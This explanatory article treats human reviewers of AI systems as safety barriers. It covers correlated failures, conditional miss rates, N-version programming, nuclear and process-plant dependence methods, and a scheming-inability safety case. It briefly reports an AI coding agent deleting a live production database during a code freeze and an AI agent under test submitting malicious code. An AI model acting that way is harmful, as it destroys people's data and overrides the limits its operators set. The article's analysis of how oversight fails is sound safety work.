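# Human oversight as an independent safety barrier

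## What makes a check an independent barrier

Human oversight of an automated system means that a person, the reviewer, checks what the system produces or does and steps in when it goes wrong. The system may be an artificial intelligence (AI) model or something simpler. The reviewer may approve each action, watch actions as they happen, or go through the record afterwards. A radiologist who checks an AI tool's reading of a head scan is a reviewer, and so is a programmer who approves a coding agent's commands before they run.

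Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe human oversight as a control and safety layer, and judge it by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. On that view, reviewers can be assessed like other safety equipment, by how often they fail and whether they fail on the same occasions as the system they back up.

### Barriers and their holes

A barrier is anything that can by itself stop an error from becoming harm. A relief valve on a boiler is a barrier, but an alarm becomes one only when someone hears it and can act. Likewise, a reviewer must both notice the error and stop it to count as a barrier.

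Every barrier has failure modes. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, define a failure mode as a condition in which a safety technique has a non-negligible chance of failing. For the radiologist, a faint bleed at the end of a night shift might be one. Dangerous industries therefore stack several barriers so that safety survives the failure of some of them, a strategy called defence in depth. Nuclear plants combine reliable normal operation with surveillance and emergency plans. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) found that AI developers were adopting the same strategy, with safeguards in training, at deployment and after release.

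The usual picture of defence in depth comes from James Reason, a psychologist who studied accidents. Each barrier is a slice of Swiss cheese, and its weaknesses are the holes. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes the holes as opening and closing at random, with harm getting through when they all happen to line up.

Not all the holes in Reason's Swiss cheese model arise by chance. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide (or Bias) the Understanding and Analysis of Risks* distinguishes active failures, which are the errors and violations of frontline workers, from latent failures, such as a poor management decision or a flawed design. A latent failure can easily create holes in several slices at once. If a hospital buys a scanner that blurs one region of the image, neither the AI tool nor the radiologist can see that region clearly.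 Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one cause makes two supposedly separate barriers fail together.

Dung and Mai compare two extreme cases. Suppose there are ten safety techniques, each of which fails 10% of the time, and harm follows only if all ten fail at once. If the failures are independent, that happens once in ten billion times. If they are perfectly correlated, so that each technique fails exactly when the others do, it happens 10% of the time, and nine of the ten techniques add no protection. In that case, a single technique that failed 1% of the time would be ten times safer than all ten combined.

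Real safeguards fall somewhere between full independence and complete overlap, and it is easy to overestimate how independent they are. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) projects that a person who catches 80% of hazards, paired with a weak AI that catches 60%, will miss only 8%. That figure is 20% of 40%, which is right if their misses are independent. But if the AI also misses every hazard that the person misses, the pair misses 20%, the same as the person alone.

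### Independence as a comparison of two rates

A reviewer's independence from a system can be measured by comparing two rates. The miss rate is the share of errors the reviewer misses when working without the system's output. The conditional miss rate is the share of the system's actual errors that the same reviewer misses in real working conditions. The reviewer is independent if the conditional miss rate is no higher than the miss rate. If it is higher, the difference measures how dependent the reviewer is on the system.

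Suppose a radiologist reading alone misses 5 bleeds in 100, but misses 30 of every 100 that the AI tool has missed. The dependence is the difference between these rates, 25 percentage points. For a patient whose bleed the tool has missed, the relevant rate is 30%.

This kind of dependence can arise in two ways. The radiologist may have read "no bleed" on the screen first and looked less hard, which hiding the tool's answer would prevent. Or the tool may miss the faint bleeds that people also miss, in which case both would make the same errors even if the radiologist never saw the tool's answer.

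Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, makes the same comparison for AI models that write, defend and test software. Ghanem divides the rate at which a checker misses the builder's own flaws by the rate at which it misses flaws that someone else planted. A ratio of one means independence, and the ratio can fall below one if the checker's method is strong where the builder is weak. Ghanem treats independence as a property of the pair of builder and checker, so the same reviewer can be independent of one system and heavily dependent on another. Updating the model creates a new pair, so Ghanem recommends repeating the measurement after an update.

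The same comparison works between any two barriers, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the counts needed to make it for human approval and an automated check. Claude Code is a programming agent whose users can approve its commands one by one or leave that to the automated check. Anthropic had an outside vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replace one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands and let 116 through, of which the testers had blocked 6.

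If the two barriers had been independent, people would have blocked about 13.6% of the 116 commands the automated check missed, or roughly 16. They blocked six, about 5%. The testers were answering ordinary permission prompts, not reviewing the check's verdicts, so they and the check probably misclassified some of the same commands as harmless. Six is a small number, the testers had no projects of their own at stake, and Anthropic was making a case for the automated check. Even so, people did worst on the commands the check had missed, which are the only ones that need a second barrier.

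A reviewer's overall accuracy can rise while they become a worse barrier against the AI's errors. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on safety-relevant tasks in six domains. They found considerable room for people and AI to make up for each other's mistakes. But with the forms of AI assistance they tried, people corrected the AI's errors less often, even where their overall accuracy rose. Someone who relies on a system that is mostly right will be right more often, but will also go along with it more often when it is wrong.

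### A separate department and the last word

Safety arguments often cite organisational separation as proof of independence, meaning that the reviewer is a different person, perhaps in a different department or company. This approach has a respectable precedent in IEEE Standard 1012, an engineering standard for verifying systems and software, which defines independence along technical, managerial and financial lines. Ghanem objects that two organisations can be separate in all three respects and still license the same AI model, so that they comply with the standard but share the model's blind spots. Ghanem grants that the criteria remain useful for human reviewers, since they were written with people in mind. A reviewer who does not answer to the project manager is free of one cause of joint failure, but may still read the same faulty log as the system, which an organisation chart will not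 show.

The other common substitute for an independent check is formal authority. Requiring a person's signature doesn't ensure that the person can judge the decision independently. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, describe people whose job is to approve decisions a computer has already made, and call the result a "veneer" of oversight. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer cannot, in practice, exercise independent judgement. It proposes testing whether reviewers have the expertise, time, evidence, authority and organisational protection they need.

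Claude Code users can refuse any permission prompt, but according to Anthropic they approve 97% of them. That figure alone is weak evidence of careless review, because most of the commands are probably safe. However, users reject 39% of the plans Claude submits for approval. They have the same power to refuse in both cases, but they evidently read a plan more carefully than the hundredth permission prompt of the day.

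A reviewer needs the power to refuse in order to act as a barrier, because spotting an error doesn't protect anyone if the reviewer can't stop it. But the reviewer can use that power only after noticing a problem, and independence concerns whether they notice it.

### Three positions, and what each can still prevent

*Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 research seminar, lists several forms of human involvement. Three are the usual positions for a reviewer: approving an output before it takes effect ("in the loop"), monitoring with the possibility of intervening ("on the loop"), and examining the output afterwards.

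Approval before action can in principle stop any single error, including an irreversible one. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recounts how, on July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. Only a reviewer who had to approve the update beforehand could have kept it from going out at all. But when a system acts in seconds, an approval step becomes a bottleneck, and Ghanem expects organisations to remove it.

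Monitoring cannot prevent the first wrong action, but it can stop the ones that follow. In August 2012, a faulty code deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. A monitor who understood what was happening after five minutes could have prevented much of that loss, but one who took an hour would have been too late to prevent any of it. The value of monitoring therefore depends on how quickly a sign of trouble appears and how quickly the monitor can understand it and halt the system, compared with how fast the harm builds up.

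Reviewing an error afterwards comes too late to limit the harm unless the error's effects are slow or reversible. In 2025 an AI agent on a coding platform deleted a live production database during a declared code freeze. Ghanem notes that the data was recovered because the platform had kept a snapshot. Without one, a reviewer could only have established what had been lost. Later review can still prevent the next error. In what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight, someone monitors aggregate results over days or weeks, notices a drift that no single case would reveal, and has the system retrained or its use restricted. Manheim and Homewood similarly distinguish control, which acts before or during operation and aims to prevent failures, from oversight after the event, which detects and remedies them.

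Reviewers' roles also change without anyone deciding to change them. Ghanem describes a drift from approving each action, to watching many, to receiving a summary, partly because the system is fast and partly because people come to trust a system that is usually right. If an organisation wrote its safety argument when its reviewer approved every action, that argument may no longer describe what the reviewer does.

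### Who relies on reviewers now

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) find that policymakers, developers and deployers have converged on human oversight as a way to prevent harmful operations, put ethical priorities into practice and comply with the law. European Union law requires such oversight for high-risk systems. They add that having an overseer does not make the oversight reliable, and that people rarely ask whether adequate oversight is possible for a given system.

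Sometimes a safety case's reliance on human oversight is hard to see. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals of its own. Part of the argument was that a model would need the stealth of a top human expert to do so, based on the premise that people under the company's default oversight cannot cause severe harm. *Lessons from External Review* reports that six outside reviewers found no formal threat modelling, worked examples or case studies for that premise, only an intuitive analogy with human employees. The published case also gave no details of the oversight that would apply to the model, so a good part of the argument depended on unspecified human reviewers.

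Human checks do sometimes work. In August 2026 Scientific American reported that a software maintainer's refusal had stopped malicious code from an AI agent that the UK's AI Security Institute was testing. Although human review did very badly in Anthropic's own experiment, the company still advises users to check Claude's actions themselves before high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

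### The assessor's questions

The answers to seven questions determine how much credit such a reviewer deserves, meaning how much risk reduction a safety argument may claim for it as a barrier. The first six questions cover reasons why the reviewer and the system might fail together, or why the reviewer might fail to act. A bad enough answer to any of these six can make the tests in the seventh unnecessary.

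1. What does the safety argument claim for the reviewer? It should name the errors, the reviewer's position and the amount of credit. "A human is in the loop" names none of them.
2. What does the reviewer see? Someone who sees only the system's own summary cannot catch what the summary leaves out.
3. What sways the reviewer? The main worry is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output, or its silence, against other available evidence.
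4. What did the system learn from its reviewers? If its developers trained it on human approval, its remaining errors may be the ones that people find convincing.
5. Does the reviewer stay alert, through a long shift and through years in which the system is nearly always right?
6. Can the reviewer refuse, with the authority to stop the system, the time to do it, and no penalty afterwards?
7. What do tests show? The most direct test puts planted errors, which the assessor already knows about, into the reviewer's normal work and counts how many get through.

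## How much protection is lost when human and system err on the same cases

An error does harm when the system makes it and the reviewer then lets it through. For a case picked at random, the chance of both happening is

P(uncaught error) = P(system errs) × P(reviewer misses the error, given that the system erred)

The second factor is the conditional miss rate. The formula holds for any system and any reviewer, by the definition of conditional probability. Safety arguments go wrong when they use the ordinary miss rate instead. Suppose a system errs on 2% of cases, and a reviewer working alone misses 10% of errors. Multiplying the two gives 0.2%, or one uncaught error in 500 cases. But with those same two averages, the actual rate could be anywhere from zero to 2%.

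### Cases that are hard for both

Where the true figure lies in that range depends on whether the system and the reviewer have trouble with the same cases. For any one case, let s be the chance that the system errs on it, and r the chance that the reviewer, working alone, would miss an error there. If the reviewer has not seen the system's output, the chance that both fail on that case is s × r. The chance over all cases is the average of these products, which splits into two parts:

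P(uncaught error) = (average s) × (average r) + covariance of s and r

The first part is the naive 0.2%. The covariance measures how much s and r rise and fall together. It is the average, over all cases, of the product of s's deviation from its average and r's deviation from its average. It is zero if the cases where the system tends to err are unrelated to those where the reviewer does, and positive if they tend to coincide.

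Suppose that nine cases in ten are easy and one in ten is hard, with these rates:

| Cases | Share of all cases | System errs | Reviewer misses | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 0.5% | 5% | 0.025% |
| Hard | 10% | 15.5% | 55% | 8.525% |
| All | 100% | 2% | 10% | 0.875% |

The system's average error rate is still 2%, and the reviewer's average miss rate is still 10%. In 40,000 such cases the system makes 800 errors. If the reviewer's misses were independent of the system's errors, the reviewer would miss 80 of them. Instead the reviewer misses 350, which includes 9 of the 180 errors on easy cases and 341 of the 620 on hard ones. The conditional miss rate is therefore 350 in 800, or about 44%.

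The covariance accounts for the whole gap. On hard cases, the system's error rate is 13.5 percentage points above its average and the reviewer's miss rate is 45 points above its average. On easy cases, they are 1.5 and 5 points below. The product of the two deviations is positive in both groups, and the average of these products, weighted by each group's share of cases, is 0.675%. Adding this to the naive 0.2% gives 0.875%.

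The reviewer in this example never sees the system's answer, and within each class of cases the two fail independently. They still fail together far more often than you would expect from multiplying their average error rates, because hard cases make up a tenth of the work but account for more than three-quarters of the system's errors.

The reviewer is still worth having, since uncaught errors fall from 2% to 0.875%. But a safety argument that claimed a tenfold reduction would understate the uncaught errors by a factor of more than four. A test done in good faith could still support that claim, because this reviewer misses 10% of errors scattered evenly over all cases but 44% of errors distributed like the system's own.

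### Separately written programs that fail together

Software engineers ran into this problem when they tried to build reliable systems out of several unreliable programs. In N-version programming, separate teams each write a program from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and a majority vote decides the output. The calculated benefit depended on the assumption that the programs would fail independently.

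In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested that assumption. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, a different set for each so that the tests would not filter out shared faults. They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

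Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others succeeded on more than 99% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number would have been about 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Eight programs failed at once on two of the inputs.

The overlap in failures varied widely between pairs of programs. One program from Virginia failed on 323 of the million inputs, and a program from California failed on all 323 of them. The California program failed on only 936 inputs in total, or under 0.1%, but as a backup for the Virginia program it would have failed every time it was needed. Other pairs were close to independent. The worst program, with 9,656 failures, shared 15 of them with a program that failed 1,149 times, where chance predicts about 11. This fits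 Ghanem's point that independence is a property of a particular pair.

No student saw another's program, so influence between them cannot easily explain the overlap. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others. When they asked the students which parts had given them the most difficulty, the answers were "surprisingly similar". Some shared faults were subtle, such as four programmers comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. This method is correct in exact arithmetic but sometimes gives the wrong answer at limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. That fault made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did.

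This result may not generalise widely, because the programs were short and the programmers were students. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one application they had tested. They also raised another possible explanation, that compilers and testing remove one-off mistakes more easily than shared ones, so a disproportionate number of the remaining faults are shared. This would be just as bad for an assessor, because a reviewer also faces the errors that remain after earlier checks have removed the obvious ones.

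Theory predicts that failures will overlap even when two programs are chosen separately. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) explains a model that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985. The model defines the difficulty of an input as the chance that a program chosen at random, from all those that teams might have written, fails on it. Two programs chosen separately fail independently on any particular input, but over all inputs the chance that both fail is the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty. The variance is positive unless every input is equally hard, so the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent over all inputs.

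Littlewood and colleagues give an invented example in which a program fails on 0.58% of inputs. If two such programs failed independently, both would fail on about 0.003% of inputs, but the true figure is 0.37%, roughly a hundred times higher. The difference is so large because nearly all the inputs are trivial and the failures are concentrated in the remaining 1%. A reviewer who checks a very reliable system may well be in this position, since the few errors left are unlikely to be spread evenly over its work.

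AI-written programs show the same pattern. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original missile specification to AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million inputs, at least two of these programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. The most common fault was calculating the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them, as the specification required. The two circles often differ, and agents from different companies made the same mistake.

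Some of the AI programs also went wrong when comparing angles at limited precision, much as the students had about forty years earlier. This suggests that people and AI models find some of the same problems difficult, though a handful of programs for one specification cannot show how common this is. Ron and colleagues trace the angle failures to an ambiguity in the specification, whereas Knight and Leveson thought that none of their shared faults came from the specification. If an unclear specification is to blame, the remedy is to fix it, since a reviewer who works from the same text as the system may misread it in the same way.

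A second barrier can still add protection when it shares some errors with the first. In Knight and Leveson's data, groups of three programs that decided by majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, though Littlewood and colleagues note that some groups did worse than some single programs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of the expected benefit remains, using solutions to 224 programming problems from twelve AI models. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, the share fell below 30%. A similar calculation gives 62.5% for the reviewer in the worked example, who removed 1.125 percentage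 points of error, where an independent reviewer would have removed 1.8.

### Reviewers with different strengths

The covariance can also be negative, in which case the pair does better than it would if the two failed independently. Littlewood and colleagues describe how Littlewood and Miller extended the earlier model to programs written by different methods, where each method has its own pattern of difficulty and what is hard for one may be easy for the other.

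A second reviewer of the same system might miss 11% of errors on the cases that are easy for the system and only 1% on the cases that are hard for it. This reviewer's average miss rate is still 10%, but only about 26 of the system's 800 errors in 40,000 cases would get through, compared with 350 for the first reviewer and 80 if human and system errors were independent. Even a reviewer with twice the miss rate on both kinds of case, 22% and 2%, would let through only about 52. An assessor who compares reviewers on average accuracy alone can therefore easily choose the worse barrier.

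A reviewer is more likely to have different strengths from the system if they use a different method or different evidence. Someone who phones a supplier to confirm a change of bank details can catch a forged email that would fool both the system and a careful reader. Aircraft designers use the same idea when they fit instruments that measure speed or altitude by different physical principles.

Negative covariance is hard to establish, though. Littlewood and Miller calculated correlations from two experiments. They found a positive correlation in Knight and Leveson's data and a negative one in a study that used deliberately inserted errors, which Littlewood and colleagues call rather contrived. At the time, they saw no way to justify assuming a negative value in a real application. If that assumption could be justified, the independence calculation would give a safe upper limit on joint failure.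 They conclude that without such evidence, the level of dependence has to be measured.

### When the reviewer sees the system's output

So far the reviewer has worked without seeing the system's output, but most reviewers do see it. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) models both arrangements for breast cancer screening, where a computer tool marks suspicious features on an X-ray and a human reader decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. The paper considers only patients who have cancer, so every failure is a missed cancer.

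In their "parallel detection" model, the reader first examines the X-ray unaided, then looks at the tool's marks and reconsiders. The work has two stages. A feature passes the detection stage if either the reader or the tool notices it. The reader alone then has to classify it as probable cancer or not. The chance of a missed cancer is therefore

P(missed cancer) = P(both miss the feature) + P(at least one notices it, but the reader misclassifies it)

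The first term is the product of the two detection failure rates plus their covariance. Suppose the tool overlooks 10% of cancers, the reader overlooks 20%, and the reader misclassifies 10% of the cancers that either one notices. With no covariance or other dependence, 2% of cancers fail at detection and another 9.8% at classification. In this example, most of the remaining failures are classification errors, which the tool cannot prevent.

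The model would be convenient because an analyst could take the reader's failure rates from the plentiful data on people who read X-rays without a tool. Strigini and colleagues distrust it for several reasons. Having the tool may change how well readers detect or classify features. The covariance may be impossible to estimate in practice. Readers may not detect and classify in separate steps, in which case nobody can measure a failure rate for each. And a reader may judge a feature differently depending on who found it, which would make the two stages depend on each other even within a single X-ray.

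They also doubt that readers would follow the procedure and look at the X-ray without the marks first. Looking at both together is quicker, nothing in the clinic necessarily prevents it, and a reader might start doing it without noticing. A safety argument that relies on an unaided first look therefore needs evidence that readers actually take one.

Their second model, "sequential operation", makes no assumption about how the tool affects the reader. It has one miss rate for cases where the tool succeeded and another for cases where it failed:

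P(missed cancer) = P(tool succeeds) × P(reader misses, given that the tool succeeded) + P(tool fails) × P(reader misses, given that the tool failed)

The last term is the joint failure described at the start of this section. The other term covers cancers that the tool marked and the reader dismissed. Both rates come from readers who see the tool's output, so they include any influence it has on them and any difficulty that the tool and the reader share.

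To allow for difficulty, Strigini and colleagues apply the formula to each class of cases and then weight the classes by how common they are. They illustrate this with invented figures that they consider realistic in scale:

| Cases | Share in trial | Share in practice | Tool fails | Reader misses if tool failed | Reader misses if tool succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 90% | 7% | 18% | 14% |
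| Difficult | 20% | 10% | 41% | 90% | 40% |

On these figures, readers miss 23.5% of cancers in the trial and 18.9% in practice. The conditional miss rate, which is the share of cancers unmarked by the tool that readers also miss, differs more, at about 61% in the trial and 46% in practice. The readers and the tool are the same in both settings, and the rates differ only because the trial has a larger share of difficult cases. A conditional miss rate measured in one setting is therefore a poor guide to another unless the assessor adjusts for the mix of cases.

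The example also shows that a better system may help only a little. Cutting the tool's failures on easy cases to a tenth lowers the overall miss rate in practice only from 18.9% to 18.7%. The same improvement on difficult cases lowers it to 17.1%, although easy cases are nine times as common. Readers do 4 percentage points worse on easy cases when the tool fails than when it succeeds, and 50 points worse on difficult cases. Even with a tool that never failed, 16.6% of cancers would be missed unless the readers changed as well.

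Strigini and colleagues warn against treating that gap as the tool's influence on the reader and prefer to call it a "coherence index". A class labelled "difficult" may contain some fairly plain cases, on which the tool and the reader both tend to succeed, and some obscure ones, on which both tend to fail. The gap would then be large even if readers ignored the tool completely. It also does not show how the reader would have done without the tool. Separating influence from shared difficulty requires experiments in which the same people judge comparable cases with and without the system's output.

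### Borrowed figures for dependence

Nuclear plant analysts have long needed numerical estimates of dependence where nobody had measured it. Many use the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann (1980) set out in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, a draft for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They considered one person checking another's work. If the two were equally accurate and fully independent, the chance that both would fail would be the square of one person's error rate. Swain and Guttmann called that situation "most unusual".

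THERP has five levels of dependence between one action and the next. Each formula below gives the chance of failing at the second action given that the first has failed, where k is the chance of failing at the second action when the first has no effect on it. For a reviewer, k would be the miss rate, and the formula would give the conditional miss rate. The last column uses a miss rate of 10%.

| Level of dependence | Chance of failure after a first failure | With k = 10% |
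|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 10% |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 14.5% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 22.9% |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 55% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% |

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, write all five as a single formula:

P(second fails, given that the first failed) = a + (1 − a) × k

Here a is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. The five levels set it at 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 and 1. The formula works as if the first failure guaranteed the second in a share a of cases, and the second action failed at its usual rate in the rest. For the reviewer in the worked example, with a miss rate of 10% and a conditional miss rate of about 44%, a is 0.375, between moderate and high dependence.

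Under the formula, the conditional miss rate never falls below a, however small k becomes. A reviewer can therefore cut uncaught errors by at most a factor of 20 at low dependence, 7 at moderate dependence, and 2 at high dependence. Training that lowers the miss rate but not the dependence soon brings little further reduction in uncaught errors.

Swain and Guttmann developed the equations for successive human actions, either two steps by one operator or the work of two people, so applying them to a person who reviews an AI system is an analogy. In choosing a level of dependence, they judge it to be greater when actions are close together in time and place or serve related functions, and when the people are similar in training, status and responsibility. These criteria give an assessor little help in deciding how similar a radiologist is to an image-reading model. The equations also leave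 out negative dependence, which Swain and Guttmann considered rare in the cooperative atmosphere of a nuclear plant, so they cannot represent a reviewer who does best on the cases the system handles worst.

Later work in the nuclear field pays more attention to causes. In *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, which covers a simpler method derived partly from THERP, Whaley and Kelly (2012) argue that dependence between larger human failures comes from a mistaken understanding of the situation that persists from one action to the next. A different crew or a long interval doesn't necessarily remove this dependence, but new information can if people don't explain it away. They also argue that a mistake based on a wrong diagnosis makes the next failure more likely, whereas a slip by someone who understands the situation doesn't. By the same reasoning, a reviewer should be a better barrier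 against a system's random glitches than against errors caused by evidence that tends to mislead the reviewer too.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's newer method drops the fixed levels. In *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)* (Kichline, Xing and Chang, 2021), the analyst identifies how the first failure changes the conditions for the second, for instance by using up time or by leaving people with the same mistaken understanding of events, and then raises the probability of the second failure for each cause that applies. This takes more work than picking a level from a table, but it produces a list of reasons that someone else can check.

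THERP's constants are poorly supported even for their intended use. Yang and Park report that the values of a had no documented technical basis, and that the handbook recommended revising them as data became available, but analysts have still used them unchanged for more than four decades. Yang and Park estimated a from errors that student operators made while starting up a simulated reactor. Across eight pairs of actions, the estimates ran from about 20% to 100%, all above THERP's moderate level of 14.3%.

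These measurements rest on too little data to replace the old constants. Each pair had only 12 to 16 trials, and in six of the eight pairs both actions failed together just once. One of the two estimates of 100% comes from a single trial in which both actions failed. The published table includes only pairs with at least one joint failure, so it leaves out any pair that would have scored zero. Yang and Park also had to assume a value for k, and they describe the analysis as preliminary. Still, the spread in the estimates is a reason to doubt that one standard level could suit every pair of actions, let alone every reviewer of an AI system.

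Until an assessor has data on the actual reviewer, the five levels are more useful for testing a safety argument than for estimating a conditional miss rate. If a system errs on 2% of cases and a reviewer has a 10% miss rate, the uncaught error rates are 0.2%, 0.29%, 0.46%, 1.1% and 2%, going from zero to complete dependence. If the use can tolerate 1.1%, the argument holds even under high dependence, and the exact conditional miss rate matters little. If it can tolerate only 0.25%, even low dependence is too much, and the argument needs direct evidence that this reviewer catches this system's errors.

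## Stating what the reviewer is relied on to do, and the tests used in plants and reactors

The safety argument has to specify which of a system's errors count before anyone can measure how often a reviewer misses them. "A human approves every payment" only describes a step in a process. To make it a claim that a test could disprove, the writer has to name the error, the signal that reveals it, what the reviewer must decide and do, the deadline, and the assumed failure rate.

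Suppose an AI system handles a company's invoices and sometimes accepts forged requests to change a supplier's bank details. The claim for the clerk who checks its work might be:

| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Error | The system accepts a forged change to a supplier's bank details |
| Signal | The payment software, which the system cannot edit, holds any payment to a new account and alerts the clerk |
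| Decision and action | The clerk phones the supplier on a number already on file, and cancels the payment unless the supplier confirms the change |
| Deadline | Before the 4 p.m. payment run |
| Assumed failure rate | The clerk lets through 1 in 10 of the forged changes that the system accepts |

The failure rate is a conditional miss rate, because it covers only forgeries that have already got past the system. The claim does not cover catching duplicate invoices or wrong amounts. The clerk may notice some of those too, but relying on that would require a separate claim with its own signal and figure.

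Process plants, such as refineries and chemical works, already have to specify their alarms in much this way. Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), says in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that every alarm should have a defined response and leave operators enough time to carry it out. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* adds that an alarm function meant to prevent a major accident includes the sensor, the alarm display, the operator's response and the equipment the operator uses to carry it out.

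The failure rate should therefore cover that whole chain. If the payment software fails to hold 5% of the forged changes, and the clerk mishandles 10% of those it holds, the barrier fails for 14.5% of all forged changes.

### When a process plant counts an operator

Many process plants calculate their risks with layer of protection analysis (LOPA). An analyst estimates how often a dangerous event begins, then multiplies that frequency by the chance that each barrier fails when needed (its probability of failure on demand). If a tank starts to overfill once every 10 years, and the operator fails to stop it one time in ten, it overflows about once every 100 years. The multiplication is valid only if the barriers are independent, so LOPA has strict rules about when an operator counts as a barrier.

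Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, explain these rules, which come largely from chemical industry guidelines. An IPL is an independent protection layer, the industry's term for a barrier that earns credit. They are safety consultants who favour crediting people, partly because an operator can recognise a false alarm and avoid a needless shutdown. But they require the operator to be independent of the initiating event and of the other barriers, capable of the task, fast enough, tested and audited.

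Independence means that no single failure can disable two barriers. An operator whose mistake began the event therefore does not count as a barrier against it, because the cause of the mistake, such as fatigue, distraction or faulty instructions, may still be present when the correction is needed. Similarly, an alarm from the plant's basic control system does not count as a barrier against that system's failure, or as an extra barrier if the analysis already counts the control system as one.

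One of their examples is a group of storage tanks where operators watch a level gauge and must switch tanks before one runs low. If the operators fail to switch in time, the analysis gives no credit to the gauge or its low-level alarm, because both were part of the arrangement that failed. It can credit a separate level sensor in the plant's safety system, since that sensor's alarm leaves more than 60 minutes to act. The analysis still recommends a written response guide and yearly practice for each operator.

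Capability includes physical ability, such as being strong enough to close the valve. The instructions and training must also suit the conditions in which the event could happen, including start-up and shutdown. Everyone who might be on duty needs the training, including people who cover for illness and holidays.

The analyst compares two periods to judge whether the operator can act in time. The process safety time is the time available before the harm occurs, and the maximum allowable response time is the part of it in which the operator must finish responding. Bridges and colleagues usually want the maximum allowable response time to be at most half the process safety time. They also want it to be more than 10 minutes if the operator has to troubleshoot out in the plant, or more than 5 minutes if the operator can do everything from the control room. By these rules, an operator can't count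 as a safety barrier against an event that does its damage within 10 minutes.

The estimated total time for detection, decision and action must fit within the allowed response time. The analyst allows 5 minutes for the decision if the signal is clear and the process simple, and 10 if the operator has to work out the cause. If operators would discover the problem only on a four-hourly inspection round, detection alone takes at least four hours. A new kind of fault has no standard decision time, and LOPA gives no credit for handling one.

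The customary probability of failure on demand for an operator who passes these tests is 0.1. Bridges and colleagues let analysts assume it without further calculation if four conditions hold:

- The operator has at least 15 minutes to detect, diagnose and fix the problem.
- Written criteria and instructions cover the response.
- One person can carry it out.
- The operator can see whether the action is working.

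If any condition is not met, the plant has to calculate an error rate or collect its own data. The calculation starts from a rate of 0.0008 and multiplies it for each unfavourable circumstance. For a response that an operator practises once a year, the multiplier is about 27, which gives 0.022. Bridges and colleagues consider it normal in the industry for procedures to be no more than 75% accurate, which multiplies the rate by a further 20. This raises it to 0.44, and a response with a rate above 0.1 receives no credit.

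The same plant could still claim 0.1 under the four conditions, which require written instructions but set no standard for their accuracy. The multipliers are rough because they combine a simplified nuclear method with the consultants' own data, but the gap between 0.1 and 0.44 suggests that 0.1 applies to a well-run plant and should not be the default for every operator with an alarm.

Drills give more direct evidence. Bridges and colleagues report 98 drills covering 12 alarm responses at three companies. The operators succeeded every time, with average response times of 2 to 7 minutes against limits of 10 to 30. But the tester began each drill by handing the operator a card that described the alarm, so the drills did not measure whether the operator would have noticed it. Planted errors would also test whether people notice a problem.

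Auditing means checking that the drills, training and records are good enough to support the claimed figure. The usual schedule is one audit after the first year and then one every five years.

HSE also gives 0.1 as the typical figure for an operator in a well-designed system. It allows a figure as low as 0.01 only where the plant has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training and keeps these arrangements under review. If a plant claims a figure below 0.1, HSE treats the alarm and the operator together as a safety instrumented system, and the stricter engineering standards for such systems apply to the whole chain.

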